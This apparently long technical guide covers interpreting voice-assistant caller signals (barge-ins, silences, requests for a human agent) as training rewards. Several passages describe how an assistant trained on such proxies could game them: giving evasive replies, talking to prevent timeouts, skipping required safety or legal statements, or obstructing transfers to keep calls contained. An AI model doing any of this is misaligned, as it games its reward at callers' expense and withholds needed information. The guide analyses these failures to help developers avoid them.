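Leila hears, "There is a charge to pay on your parcel. To pay by card, say…", and breaks in with "Sorry, what charge?" The assistant explains that she owes £12 in customs duty, and she asks to pay by card. Her number is withheld, so there is no record of her earlier calls, but her question and what she says next are enough to label the barge-in as a request for clarification. The assistant's first reply is true but leaves out the amount and the reason for the charge, so the developer can mark it as incomplete and test a version that gives both first.

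Joan runs a shop and rings the parcel line several times a week. The assistant says, "Your new collection day is Monday. To confirm, say OKAY…", and she says "Okay" before it can explain how to cancel. By then she has heard the day and the word she needs to say. The assistant books Monday, and she moves on to her next parcel without returning to the booking. She usually interrupts about six replies in ten. She interrupted this one to save time, so the reply should not be penalised.

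If Joan had said "Okay" before the assistant reached "Monday", the label would be less certain. She might have expected Monday because she always gets Monday, or been talking to a customer in the shop. If she later asked which day she had agreed to, the developer would know she hadn't heard enough, but not why she had spoken. The developer should then leave the reason marked as unknown, however often she interrupts.

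The procedure labels Ruth's "Tomorrow, okay" as saving time because she spoke after hearing the delivery window, repeated a detail from the reply and didn't ask about the part she had cut off. Owen's identical call gets the same label, which is probably correct for him too because he had heard enough to know that he would have to drive to the depot.

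## Deciding whether a reply was too long

Ruth and Joan had already heard what they needed when they talked over the assistant, but interruptions like theirs don't by themselves show that a reply was too long, or justify training the assistant to shorten every reply that callers interrupt. Callers interrupt longer replies more often even when they are no more impatient, just as noise causes more false interruptions during longer replies.

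### Counting by the second

Suppose a caller has the same small chance h of interrupting in every second of a reply. The chance that the caller lets a very short time dt pass is 1 − h·dt. Multiplying these chances over a reply of L seconds gives exp(−hL), so the caller interrupts at some point with probability

1 − exp(−hL).

At h = 0.03, callers interrupt 11.3% of 4-second replies and 30.2% of 12-second replies, although they are equally patient with both.

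Interruptions per second of speech are a fairer measure than a plain count, provided the developer counts only the seconds callers heard, not the full playing time of each reply. Over 1,000 calls, the 4-second reply draws 113 interruptions in about 3,770 seconds of heard speech, and the 12-second reply draws 302 in about 10,080. Both rates are 3% per second. Dividing by the full playing-time totals of 4,000 and 12,000 seconds would give 2.8% and 2.5%, which makes the longer reply look better than it is.

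Interruption rates for simulated callers also depend on the denominator. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), an audit of such simulators, describes one that, at its highest setting, interrupted 0.538 times per assistant turn, or at 29.4% of the pauses where it could interrupt. Each interruption ends the turn, which removes any later pauses in that turn from the count of opportunities.

Listening time favors longer replies, the opposite bias to a plain count. A patent application, *System And Method For Prompt Modification Based on Caller Hang Ups* (2017), proposes alternating versions of a telephone greeting from call to call and keeping the one callers listen to longest before hanging up. If callers leave at a constant 3% per second, they hear an average of 3.8 seconds of a 4-second greeting and 10.1 seconds of a 12-second one, so the longer greeting would be kept regardless of its content. The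 application also describes counting hang-ups per second of play time, which avoids this bias.

Even a rate per second can make a long reply look better than it is, because impatient callers leave early. If half the callers have a 6% chance of interrupting each second and the other half 1%, the average starts at 3.5% and falls to 2.8% by the twelfth second, though no caller has become more patient. Comparing two replies over the same stretch, such as their first four seconds, is safer.

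### Where the interruptions cluster

The chance that a caller interrupts is rarely constant throughout a reply, and the point at which it rises is informative. The table shows two ways 1,000 callers might produce about 300 interruptions of reply 4 from Ruth's call, extended to 12 seconds with an invented ending.

| Phrase | Seconds | Interruptions at a constant 3% per second | Interruptions if they cluster | Clustered rate per second |
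|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel is at the depot." | 2 | 58 | 20 | 1.0% |
| "It will arrive tomorrow between nine and one." | 4 | 106 | 40 | 1.0% |
| "If nobody is in, the driver will take it to the nearest parcel shop." | 6 | 138 | 240 | 4.9% |

In the clustered case, few callers object to the first six seconds, and many stop listening once they know the delivery time, so the phrase about the parcel shop is the one to test. If the rate jumps during the opening words instead, the developer should first check whether the assistant found the right parcel.

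As with single barge-ins, the developer has to allow for reaction time before matching interruptions to phrases. The method in the patent application subtracts a constant that covers both reaction time and the system's processing time.

### What the caller never heard

A cluster shows where callers stopped listening, but not whether they needed the rest. Ruth never heard about the parcel shop, and the log of her first call will be the same whether or not she needed to. If she is at home tomorrow, she has lost nothing, but if she goes out, she won't know where her parcel is and may have to ring again.

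Comparing callers who interrupted with callers who listened to the end doesn't settle whether a reply was too long, because the two groups differ in other ways. On the Kyoto bus information line, for example, some of the most frequent interrupters were regular callers who knew the system well.

A caller who interrupts a reply to ask a question may want to hear the rest but never get it, because the assistant doesn't resume. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five voice agents that had instructions to resume a report after an interruption. On average they resumed 74% of the time after the user asked them to pause, but only 49% of the time after the user asked a question, even though every agent answered the question. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses but still left out required information in 43% of cases.

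Simulated callers can't supply the missing evidence either, because their designers decide in advance what an interruption means. The benchmark *τ-Voice* (2026) uses a language model to decide when its simulated caller should interrupt, with instructions to consider whether the caller has heard enough and whether the assistant has just finished the sentence with all the information the caller wanted. Testing reply length on this simulator would mostly reproduce these assumptions. The simulator also interrupts far more often than people seem to. Witt's work suggests an upper figure of 25% of responses for people, while *Prompts versus Rules* counted 219 interruptions in 346 assistant turns with the simulator. Lee and colleagues sampled a quarter of user turns for possible barge-ins without regard to the length of the reply, so their data can't show how length affects interruption.

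### Varying length and order at random

The remedy is to give callers different versions of a reply at random and compare the outcomes. On the parcel line, some callers could hear all 12 seconds of reply 4 and others only the first six. A third group could hear the first six seconds followed by "Will somebody be in?", and then the parcel-shop instructions if they say no.

The developer then compares how many callers in each group got what they needed, how many asked a follow-up question about the missing part, and how many rang again about the same parcel. If callers who heard the six-second version ask more often what happens when nobody is in, some of them needed the missing part. If the version with the question does as well as the full version, the developer can use it instead and save most callers several seconds.

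Reordering the information in a reply gives further evidence without changing its length. For example, half the callers might hear about the parcel shop before the delivery time. If the interruptions move with a particular phrase, callers are reacting to its content, but if they come at the same second in both versions, callers may be tired of listening.

The developer should assign each caller to one version, rather than assigning each call separately, so that someone who rings back doesn't hear a different version. The comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they interrupted, because leaving out the interrupters would bring back the differences that random assignment removed. The groups must also be large enough to detect a change in the chosen outcome. If 10% of callers normally ring again within a week, detecting a rise to 11% with 80% probability takes about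 15,000 callers per version. Detecting a rise in follow-up questions from 1% to 4% takes only a few hundred.

Recorded prompts are easy to vary in length, but an assistant that composes each reply needs some control over duration. *TiCo* (2026) trains a spoken model to insert markers of elapsed time as it generates a reply, then rewards it for keeping to the requested length. A developer could request random lengths from such a model, but would still have to check what each version left out.

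### What tests of shorter replies have found

Speech Technology's *VUI Study Finds Simpler Is Better* (2008) reports a field test by Ethan Levine and David Suendermann of SpeechCycle, a company that built telephone assistants. They worked on a phone line that handled cable television faults and took millions of calls a month. The original menu opened with a long explanation of how to use it, then listed six kinds of problem. Levine said most people just chose the last thing they heard.

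They tried two replacements, with 9,000 to 10,000 calls for each version. Both dropped the introduction. One split the options between two menus, so callers heard the less common problems only if they said "Help me with something else". The other kept them all in a single menu.

The single menu did best, and its calls were the most likely to end without an agent. With the split menu, callers tended to ask for something else even when the first menu had listed their problem. Levine and Suendermann concluded that brevity helped the system identify the caller's problem a little, and improved their indicators of caller experience more. The version with the shortest first menu still did worse than the single menu, which suggests that cutting the introduction helped and postponing the options did not. The article gives no percentages or repeat-call figures, and the versions differed in wording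 as well as length, so the test can't isolate the effect of length.

SpeechCycle went on to run such comparisons routinely, using a component called a Contender that sends each call to one of several alternatives at random. *Large-scale experiments on data-driven design of commercial spoken dialog systems* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2011) reported on 26 Contenders and about 15 million calls. By *One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012), the total had reached 233 Contenders and 39 million calls. The Contenders compared prompts, the order of steps and time-out settings, among other things. As the evidence for an alternative grows, the system gradually sends it more calls, but a few still go to the others in case conditions change. The ten most successful Contenders added about 100,000 automated calls a month.

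These tests show that random variation is practical on busy lines, but their measure of success favours short calls. Suendermann and Pieraccini use the reward R = T_A·A − T, where A is the share of calls automated, T is the average call time, and T_A is the call time that one automated call is worth. Suppose T_A is 300 seconds, and a shorter reply cuts 10 seconds from the average call but lowers automation by two percentage points. The reward loses 6 seconds from the drop in automation and gains 10 from the shorter calls, so the shorter reply scores higher although the system completes fewer calls. The formula has no term for repeat calls, which could show whether callers had missed something they needed.

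Experiments outside phone calls show no general preference for short replies. In *Keep it Short* (Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 2022), 72 people made eight requests to a browser-based assistant, which answered each in three styles. Full sentences took a median of 4.03 seconds, keyword replies such as "Weather tomorrow: sunny, 5 to -3 degrees" took 2.38, and the shortest replies took 1.13. There was no clear favourite overall, though keyword replies ranked first for five of the eight requests. Participants rated a bare "Okay" as less helpful than "Timer, 10 minutes", which let them check that the assistant had heard the right number. Older participants tended to prefer longer replies, but the correlation was weak (0.25) and the median age was only 23.

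Rey, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people to rank spoken answers about personal health data. Participants strongly preferred full sentences, even though these took longest. In an older experiment at AT&T Labs, Walker and Narayanan studied how to read out complex lists to people choosing flights. Giving people all the information needed for a decision at once helped them most in completing the task.

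Automatic judges are no substitute for these comparisons. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that listen to two spoken replies and pick the better one. When people had rated the replies as equal, every model tended to pick the longer one. Developers who rely on such a judge instead of barge-in counts will therefore tend to favour long replies rather than short ones.

### Telling a brief reply from an evasive one

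A reply can be short because it leaves out words the caller doesn't need, or because it leaves out the answer. To tell the difference, the developer can list what the caller needs to act, then check that the reply states or offers each item. Somebody who knows the subject should write the list before looking at how callers reacted. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses a similar standard for text chat, measuring length beyond a minimal sufficient answer.

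Suppose Amir paid £9 for next-day delivery and his parcel came two days late. He asks the parcel line for his money back. The assistant might give any of these replies, with durations estimated at two and a half words per second:

- Full (25 seconds): "I'm sorry your parcel was late. We guarantee next-day delivery, and if we miss it we refund the delivery charge, but not the price of the goods. You can have your £9 back if you claim by the twentieth of June. The money takes about five working days to reach your card. Would you like me to file the claim now?"
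- Brief (11 seconds): "Yes, you can have your £9 back if you claim by the twentieth of June. Shall I file the claim now and text you the payment date?"
- Evasive (10 seconds): "Refunds depend on the service you bought and the terms that apply to it. Is there anything else I can help you with today?"

| What Amir needs | Full | Brief | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether he can have a refund, and how much | Stated | Stated | Missing |
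| The deadline | Stated | Stated | Missing |
| A way to claim | Offered | Offered | Missing |
| When the money will arrive | Stated | Offered | Missing |

The brief reply passes and the evasive one fails, though they are almost the same length. If callers had a constant 3% chance of interrupting each second, they would interrupt 53% of the full replies, 28% of the brief ones and 26% of the evasive ones. A reward based only on interruptions would therefore rank the evasive reply highest.

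As written, the full reply passes the test, but Amir has to wait 11 seconds to learn that he can have a refund. At the same rate, 28% of callers would interrupt before then. The developer should apply the test to the words the caller heard as well as to the whole reply. Moving the answer to the front would help those callers without shortening the reply.

An offer counts only if accepting it gets the caller what the reply left out. If the evasive reply ended with "You can read our refund policy on our website", it would pass only if the page told Amir whether his parcel qualified, gave him the deadline and let him claim.

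Offering a detail also takes time. Suppose stating a detail takes four seconds, offering it takes two, and each caller who accepts the offer spends another eight. On average, offering is quicker than stating only if fewer than a quarter of callers accept. Details that most callers need should go into the reply.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores brevity separately from accuracy. It tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated customer-service and workplace scenarios. For accuracy, each conversation had to pass separate checks for completing the task, following company policy and speaking details correctly. Conciseness counted toward a second score, along with timing and progress through the conversation, so a system can't make up for a wrong fee by stating it briefly. No system passed more than half of its conversations on both scores, but this result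 doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from length.

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that length and omission are different problems. The researchers gave four AI models an account of a quarrel that ended in an injury, and checked whether the replies told the speaker to seek medical care. They took this requirement from British clinical guidance on head injuries, so it did not depend on their own opinion of what the speaker needed. Each model gave 30 replies through its text interface and 30 through its voice interface.

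All the text replies contained the advice. Out of 30 voice replies each, Claude and Gemini gave it in 25, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. Three of the models were much briefer in voice, with Gemini's median falling from 404 words to 44. But GPT's replies were about as long in voice as in text (113 and 118 words), and nine of them still left out the advice. When Gemini received the same spoken input directly through its API, all 30 replies included the advice at a median of 45 words, which shows that a short reply has room for an important warning. The study used a single scenario, and the model versions differed between interfaces, so it can't establish why some voice replies left out the advice.

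### Warnings and required statements

The speaker in that scenario had not asked whether to see a doctor. People often don't know that they need a warning, so giving it only on request is not enough. A test of reply length won't reliably show the warning's value either, because the harm it prevents may be too rare to appear among a few thousand callers. Other statements must stay because the law requires them, even if callers don't find them useful.

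In an example from the patent application on caller hang-ups, an insurer's greeting had high hang-up rates at "Calls are recorded and monitored" and at the request to give a reason for calling. A system that replaces phrases to reduce hang-ups might weaken or remove the recording notice, which the company may be legally required to give.

The developer should therefore put required statements and safety warnings on a fixed list that training can't shorten or drop, and exclude interruptions during them from the reward for reply length. The developer can still run randomized tests of their position and wording, provided every version keeps the required content and someone with legal or safety responsibility approves it.

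Callers also have to hear these statements. Avaya, which makes telephone systems, lets developers switch barge-in off for individual prompts. Pieraccini, Woudenberg and Zeljkovic (2012), in *Methods and apparatus for enforcing caller listening behavior*, object that callers can't tell why they can interrupt some prompts but not others, and may think the system isn't listening. Their patent describes a system that stops the prompt when the caller speaks and obeys reserved words such as "operator" or "help". If it detects none, it tells the caller there is important information to hear first, then repeats the prompt or plays a modified version. After a set number of interruptions, it can play the whole prompt with barge-in off.

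The patent reports no trial, so there is no evidence in it that callers find this less irritating. The method also makes calls longer whenever someone interrupts, so a developer who uses it should keep the warning short. The developer should also log whether the warning played to the end, although that doesn't prove the caller took it in. If the warning affects what the caller does next, the assistant can ask a question that depends on it, such as "Does your parcel contain any batteries?"

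## Interpreting a caller's silence

An assistant that asks "Does your parcel contain any batteries?" may detect no answer. The caller may be opening the box to look, or may have said "no" too quietly for the system to hear. In both cases the system logs a no-input timeout, as it did while Ruth looked for her delivery card. Before using timeouts in a reward, a developer has to know what starts the timer and what callers do while it runs.

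### From the timer to the last attempt

The published standard for telephone dialogues, W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), handles a silence in four steps:

1. The timer. The platform plays the reply, then starts counting. Each reply can have its own time limit, and if several play in a row, the limit of the last one applies.
2. The event. When the time runs out, the platform raises a no-input event and adds one to a counter for that question.
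3. The reprompt. By default, the platform asks the question again. The developer can write different words for later attempts and allow more time, such as five seconds at first and ten on the next try.
4. The limit. The default rules repeat the question however often the caller stays silent. To stop this, the developer writes a separate instruction for, say, the third event, which might transfer the call to an agent.

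Platforms count failed attempts differently. VoiceXML keeps separate counters for silence and for speech that matches no expected answer, so a caller who has been silent twice and misunderstood twice has not reached a limit of three on either counter. Cisco's *Input tab (Menu step)* describes a single limit for both kinds of failure, after which the call follows a branch the developer has prepared. On Cognigy's AI-agent platform, the developer sets how many times the agent asks again before it ends the call. A call that ends this way counts as contained, even if the caller was silent while fetching the right card and has just returned to the phone.

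The time limits differ too. Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, waits three seconds by default for the caller to start speaking before it times out. AWS's *Flow block in Amazon Connect* suggests a longer wait when callers have to get out a credit card. Plum Voice's *timeout* also gives a default of three seconds, while Nuance's *timeout* gives seven for the company's speech recogniser and advises a longer wait for questions that people have to think about.

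Ruth keyed in her digits 13 seconds after the assistant first asked for them. If she had found the card at the same moment under other settings, the log would have looked like this:

| Time limit | Events before Ruth finished keying in 7302 |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Timeouts at 17 and 24 seconds; her key presses cut off the third request |
| 5 seconds | Timeout at 19 seconds |
| 7 seconds | Timeout at 21 seconds |
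| 15 seconds | None |

A reward of −1 per timeout would therefore give the same caller and question a total of −2, −1 or 0, depending on a setting unrelated to the wording.

Assistants built on speech-to-speech models use a similar timer. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* describes an optional timer that starts when the caller has heard the whole reply. If the speech detector picks up nothing before the timer runs out, the model says something like "Are you still there?" In *WebSocket*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reports getting the same "speech stopped" event both when a caller finished talking and when the timer ran out. A log built from that event alone would record some silences as speech.

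A pause in the middle of an answer doesn't raise a no-input event. Amazon Connect treats 0.6 seconds of silence as the end of an answer. If a caller stops halfway through a card number to turn the card towards the light, the system may accept only half the number. The log would then show an incomplete number, although the caller was doing much the same thing as Ruth.

### What callers do while the timer runs

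The recording and the caller's next words often show why they said nothing.

| Cause | What may show it |
|---|---|
| Thinking | "Um", then a suitable answer |
| Fetching a number | Rustling, footsteps or "hang on", then the complete number |
| Not realising that the assistant expects an answer | "Hello?", or an answer as soon as the assistant speaks again |
| A muted or distant microphone | No room noise, or a very faint voice; key presses still work |
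| Speech that the system missed | The answer is on the recording |
| Talking to someone else | A conversation away from the phone |
| Having left the phone | No response to any reprompt |
| Having nothing more to ask | The assistant has just given the answer, and the caller says "no, that's all" |

Callers often can't tell whether the assistant has finished. *Making Sense of Silence in Speech User Interfaces* (Levow, 1997) describes the resulting stalemate, in which the caller and the system wait for each other. The caller may eventually say "hello?" or press a key, which the recogniser often misinterprets. When two people talk on the phone, the gap between turns averages less than 0.2 seconds, and 95% of gaps are under one second. Callers have learned to expect longer gaps from machines. Levow cites a speech system that took an average of 2.6 seconds to start responding, and sometimes more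 than six, so a caller who hears nothing for three seconds may reasonably think the machine is still working.

The system can also miss an answer. The speech detector in Heins and colleagues' laboratory study failed to pick up any of the participant's speech in 151 of 1,895 interactions. Some settings discard speech by design. A VoiceXML platform with barge-in switched off doesn't keep what the caller says during a reply, so someone who says "no" before the assistant has finished a question about batteries will think they have answered, and will wait. In hotword mode, the platform keeps ignoring unlisted words after the reply ends, so a caller can talk throughout the waiting time and still appear in the log as silent.

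Other callers wait deliberately because they have heard the options, aren't sure which one fits, and expect the assistant to explain further if they say nothing. An assistant that chooses its next reply from the caller's words has no input to use when the caller is silent. Chiba, Nose and colleagues, in *Estimating the User's State before Exchanging Utterances Using Intermediate Acoustic Features*, therefore propose estimating users' state before they speak, so that the system can offer suitable help.

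### Silence after a question and after an answer

Ruth's silence came after the assistant asked for her tracking number. If it had instead said only "It will arrive tomorrow between nine and one," she might have been writing down the time, waiting to hear more, or ready to end the call. Because the assistant would not have asked her for anything, her silence would not show that she had failed to understand, and replying "Sorry, I didn't hear anything" would be odd.

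VoiceXML starts the timer only when the system is waiting for input, but it can play an answer and a follow-up question as one sequence, as in "It will arrive tomorrow between nine and one. Is there anything else?" If nobody responds, the timeout applies to the closing question. A developer who applies it to the whole sequence would penalise a clear delivery time because the caller had no further questions. If a developer switches on OpenAI's timer, it can run out after any reply, including a plain statement.

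Developers should record whether each reply asked the caller for something, so that silence after a request can be separated from silence after an answer. When a caller is silent after an answer, a short offer such as "Would you like me to repeat that?" can help identify the cause. If the caller says "No, that's fine", the silence was harmless. A response like "Yes, which day was it?" means the caller missed part of the answer, though the cause could be a bad line rather than the wording.

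### How long callers take to answer

*Caller response timing patterns in spoken dialog systems* (Witt, 2012) analysed calls to live commercial systems. When callers began responding after the assistant had finished speaking, their response times clustered around a single peak, which came earlier or later depending on the type of question.

A related patent, Witt-ehsani (2014), *Method and Apparatus of Estimating Optimum Dialog State Timeout Settings*, gives figures for two of these types. Callers took 3.6 seconds on average to respond to an open question, and 98% had responded within seven seconds. On a menu for callers who had asked for an agent at the start, 98% had responded within three seconds. A single time limit for the whole system will therefore be too short for some questions or needlessly long for others.

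The patent's method sets a separate time limit for each question. The developer collects response times, fits a curve such as the normal distribution, and finds the time by which 95% or 98% of responding callers have answered. If response times for open questions follow a normal distribution exactly, about 64% of the callers who were going to respond would still be silent after three seconds, and about 20% after five. Most timeouts under a three-second limit would then come from people who were about to speak.

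The existing limit on how long the assistant waits for an answer can distort the data used to choose a new one. Under a five-second limit, a caller who needs eight seconds to answer hears the question again, and the log may record a quick answer to the reprompt instead of a slow answer to the original question. The developer should first measure response times under a generous limit, or count the time from the end of the original question.

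Some callers regularly need longer. A person who stutters may have a block, in which they are trying to say a word but no sound comes out. A block before the first word can outlast the no-input timer, and one in the middle of an answer can easily outlast Amazon Connect's 0.6 seconds. Neither silence shows that the question was unclear.

Age may also matter, though Heins and colleagues found essentially no differences between age groups in how participants used their call-blocking service. That is weak evidence about older callers, because the 20 participants, aged 26 to 65, were spread over four age bands. Developers should compare timeouts across ages, among callers who have agreed to share their age, before assuming that one limit suits everyone.

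The limit can also change during a call. Ward and Rivera, who compared a simple dialogue system with a human operator, listed adaptive timeouts among their research priorities. An assistant could, for example, allow more time after a caller has timed out once and then given a correct answer. If the limit changes, the developer has to log the one in force at each question, or the counts from longer and shorter limits will be mixed together.

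### Timeouts in the Let's Go corpus

A count of timeouts can still help estimate how well a call is going. *A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus of the CMU Let's Go Bus Information System* (Schmitt, Ultes and Minker, 2012) presents annotated calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Raters scored the interaction quality after each exchange from 1 (extremely unsatisfactory) to 5 (satisfactory), taking into account the call up to that point.

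The corpus lists features from the system's log next to each score, including whether the current exchange timed out and how many timeouts there have been in the last few exchanges and in the call so far. The counts are useful because three timeouts in a row suggest trouble more strongly than one does. But none of these features shows what caused a timeout. A model that predicts quality from them may learn that repeated timeouts go with low scores without being able to tell a faulty microphone from a confusing question. That may be good enough for finding bad calls to review, but it is riskier in a reward, because training changes the replies to raise the score.

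### A thousand requests for a card number

The following figures are invented. A payment line asks 1,000 callers for "your card number", and 250 of them let the time run out.

| Cause | Timeouts | What would reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the card | 200 | More time, or an earlier reminder to have the card ready |
| Missed speech | 20 | A better speech detector |
| Confusion about which card | 30 | Clearer wording |

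Only 30 of the 250 timeouts (12%) are evidence that the request was badly worded. If each timeout has a reward of −1, the request averages −0.25, and its wording accounts for −0.03 of that.

If the developer changes the request to "the long number on the front of your bank card" and this halves the confusion, the average reward rises to −0.235. If the developer instead keeps the wording and doubles the time limit, so that 100 of the callers who are fetching their cards can answer in time, it rises to −0.15. The longer limit may well be worthwhile, but it raises the average almost seven times as much as the clearer question does, even though it doesn't help callers who don't know which card to use.

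Counting timeouts also misses some confused callers. If a caller reads out the number on a loyalty card, the system logs an invalid number instead of a timeout. A developer testing the wording needs to count these wrong answers along with the 30 silences.

### Labelling a silence from what comes next

The developer can find the likely cause of a timeout by checking the recording and then the caller's response to the reprompt.

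1. Listen for missed speech. In OpenAI's system, the timeout event also marks where the silent stretch of audio begins and ends, according to the programmers' reference page *Class InputAudioBufferTimeoutTriggered*. A second, more sensitive recogniser can check that stretch. If it finds an answer, the fault lies with the detector or its settings, and the timeout should not affect the score for the wording. The check should also cover the last seconds of the reply, in case the caller answered while the platform was ignoring speech.

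2. See whether the caller answers the original question. If the reprompt repeats the same words and the caller then gives a complete and correct number, they probably understood the first time and needed a moment. This is the likeliest label for Ruth, who keyed in exactly the four digits that the assistant had asked for.

3. Look for signs of confusion. "Which number?", a number from the wrong card or a request for help suggests that the wording was unclear. "Hello?" suggests that the caller didn't know it was their turn, which may call for a clearer ending to the question and no other change.

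4. Leave the rest unknown. If the caller never responds, they may have walked away, given up or muted the phone. Working key presses would point to the microphone, but complete silence up to the limit is compatible with all of these.

A reworded reprompt makes the second step harder, because a caller who answers it may have been helped by the new words or may have found the card in the meantime. To separate these effects, the developer can randomly give callers who time out either the original wording or a new one, with the same time limit. If 84% answer after the original wording and 92% after the new one, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 250 timeouts for each version, or roughly 2,000 requests at the rate in the example. If the new wording does better, at least some of the silent callers had been confused.

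The labels can be useful even if some are wrong. Suppose the procedure correctly identifies 24 of the 30 confused callers, but also labels 10 of the 200 who were fetching their cards as confused. The developer would penalise 34 timeouts, of which 24 (71%) were caused by the wording, compared with 12% if the developer penalised all 250. Missing the other six confused callers leaves less evidence to train on, but doesn't push training in the wrong direction.

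### What a penalty on silence would teach

If every timeout lowers the reward by a point, an assistant can increase its reward by preventing timeouts, whether or not this helps the caller.

The simplest way for a policy to avoid timeouts is to keep talking, because the timer starts only after a reply ends. After asking for a card number, it could describe the card, list the accepted types and remind callers to have the expiry date ready. Most callers would find their cards before it finished, so the log would contain few timeouts. But they would have to search while listening to instructions, and anyone ready sooner would have to interrupt or wait. Levow warned against replacing confusing silences with irritating, time-consuming prompts. A brief "Take your time" followed by a pause is kinder to callers, and an example in the VoiceXML standard uses similar words with a two-minute limit.

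Training could also favour questions that callers can answer without thinking. Suppose the payment line adds "Would you like to pay by card?" before the request for the number, and only 10 of the 1,000 callers fail to answer it. The total rises to 260 timeouts in 2,000 replies, so the average reward per reply improves from −0.25 to −0.13 even though callers face more silence and an extra question. Breaking an open question into a string of yes-or-no questions can have the same effect. Some callers do find short questions easier, so the developer should compare task completion rates and times rather than timeouts per reply.

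An assistant that chooses its own questions could avoid the difficult ones. It might guess which parcel a caller means instead of asking for the tracking number, or skip the question about batteries because people need time to check. This would reduce silences but lead to wrong answers and unsafe parcels. The developer should keep the required questions on the fixed list of protected statements, and should not penalize the assistant when a caller takes time to look something up and then answers correctly.

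## Interpreting a request for a human agent

Unlike silence, saying "agent" or pressing zero (a "zero-out") makes clear what the caller wants, but it doesn't show why. Some callers ask because the assistant has failed them, and others would have asked whatever it said.

The number of agent requests a system records depends on its settings. Suendermann and colleagues point out that callers can say "agent" or "help" during an announcement, when the system expects no answer, and that the recogniser has to reject doubtful sounds much more readily then than after a question. A recogniser set this strictly will also miss some real requests.

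### When the caller asks

Farida, whose delivery an agent rebooked in two minutes, might have asked for a person at any of three points in her call.

A caller who asks for a human agent at the greeting may prefer talking to people, remember a bad call, or know that the assistant can't rebook deliveries. The assistant has had no chance to fail her on this call, but it may have failed her on an earlier one. If it misheard her tracking number three times the day before, those earlier replies are to blame for the request.

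If the assistant misheard her number twice today and she then said "agent", she most likely asked because of those errors. As with Piotr's misheard address, the penalty should apply to the recognition errors, not to the apology that came just before her request.

Farida might also have asked for an agent after hearing that the parcel would arrive tomorrow between nine and one. Callers who ask at this point may want somebody to confirm the answer, or they may need an exception to it. The developer can usually tell which from what the agent does next. An agent who repeats the delivery time has probably confirmed the answer, while one who changes the day has made an exception. The assistant's answer was correct in both cases. If many callers want confirmation, the developer can test a clearer wording, but that won't help Farida, who needs to rebook her delivery, until the assistant can do that.

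### How often callers ask

In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) analysed about 60,000 logged sessions with VoiceDialer, which handled internal directory calls at Microsoft. Callers said a colleague's name, and the system tried to connect them. It succeeded in 45% of sessions. Callers pressed a key for an operator in 25% and hung up in 13%. The system transferred another 12% after reaching its error limit, and 6% after concluding that the name wasn't in the directory.

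Horvitz and Paek also count requests at each of the dialogue's four steps, but the step alone doesn't show why a caller made the request. Someone who asks for a person at the first step may dislike machines, or may have learned that the recogniser never understands a particular name. The recogniser's accuracy fell when staff joined and left and nobody retuned it. VoiceDialer also treated pressing # or * as a request, though some callers may press those keys only to finish or correct an entry.

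Other figures suggest how often automation fails, though they come mostly from text chat. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human after it failed them. That figure is self-reported, not drawn from logs. Success also varies by type of request. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* cites older research by the consultancy Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes.

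These figures don't show how many requests are preferences, failures, confirmations or exceptions, so developers have to measure the shares on their own line. They could estimate each share to within about five percentage points by listening to 400 randomly chosen requests and checking what the agent then did.

### What a completion rate measures

Suendermann and colleagues define the completion rate as completed calls divided by all calls. The rate falls when the recogniser or the company's databases fail, but also when callers choose to speak to a person or call about something the system doesn't cover. In their experience, rewording the introduction could raise the rate significantly, while a major improvement in recognising the caller's next answer might not change it at all.

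In an invented example, 1,000 people call a parcel company's voice assistant. Of these, 200 ask for a person at the greeting, and another 100 have matters that the assistant can't handle. The assistant completes 560 of the other 700 calls. Its success rate on the calls it can handle is 80%, but its completion rate across all calls is 56%.

If a new greeting persuades 100 of the 200 to try the assistant, and the assistant completes 80% of their calls too, the completion rate rises to 64%, even though the assistant is no better at handling calls. Raising its success rate on the original 700 calls from 80% to 85% instead would bring the completion rate to only 59.5%.

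Excluding everyone who asks for a person can make a voice assistant look more successful than it is. When Horvitz and Paek excluded callers who hung up or requested an operator, they reported a success rate of 66% for VoiceDialer instead of 45%. (Their rounded shares imply about 71%.) Some of the excluded callers left because the system was failing, so the higher figure overstates how well it worked.

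### What a transfer is worth

An assistant should sometimes transfer callers who haven't asked. Suppose that resolving a call is worth 10 points and failing to resolve it costs 3. A human agent resolves 90% of calls, at an extra cost of 4. The value of a transfer is then

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 − 4 = 4.7.

If the assistant has a probability p of resolving the call itself, the value of keeping the caller is

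10p − 3(1 − p) = 13p − 3.

Transferring the caller and keeping them have equal value when p, the assistant's chance of success, is about 0.59. Below that, a transfer is better. With Gartner's figures, a transfer would be slightly better for a return (58%) and much better for a billing dispute (17%), where keeping the caller has a value of −0.79.

The threshold also depends on how often human agents solve the caller's problem. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, questions whether they will if they must follow scripts or lack authority, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. If agents resolved only 60% of calls, a transfer would be worth 0.8 and the threshold would fall to 0.29.

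A reward for containment alone never favours a transfer. Suppose the assistant earns one point for each call that ends without an agent, and nothing for the rest. A transfer always earns zero. Keeping the caller earns a point if the assistant succeeds, and also if the caller gives up. For 1,000 callers whose chance of success with the assistant is 20%, keeping them all would resolve 200 calls and have a total value of −400 on the earlier scale. Transferring them all would resolve 900 and have a value of 4,700. The containment reward gives the first policy as many as 1,000 points and the second none. (A later section describes how training on such a reward can teach an assistant to obstruct callers.)

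### Adding the queue

Callers usually have to wait for an agent, which lowers the value of a transfer. If each minute of waiting subtracts 0.2 points, a ten-minute queue reduces the value from 4.7 to 2.7 and the threshold from 0.59 to 0.44. The assistant should therefore keep more callers when agents are busy and transfer more when they are free.

Horvitz and Paek built a policy that does this by comparing times:

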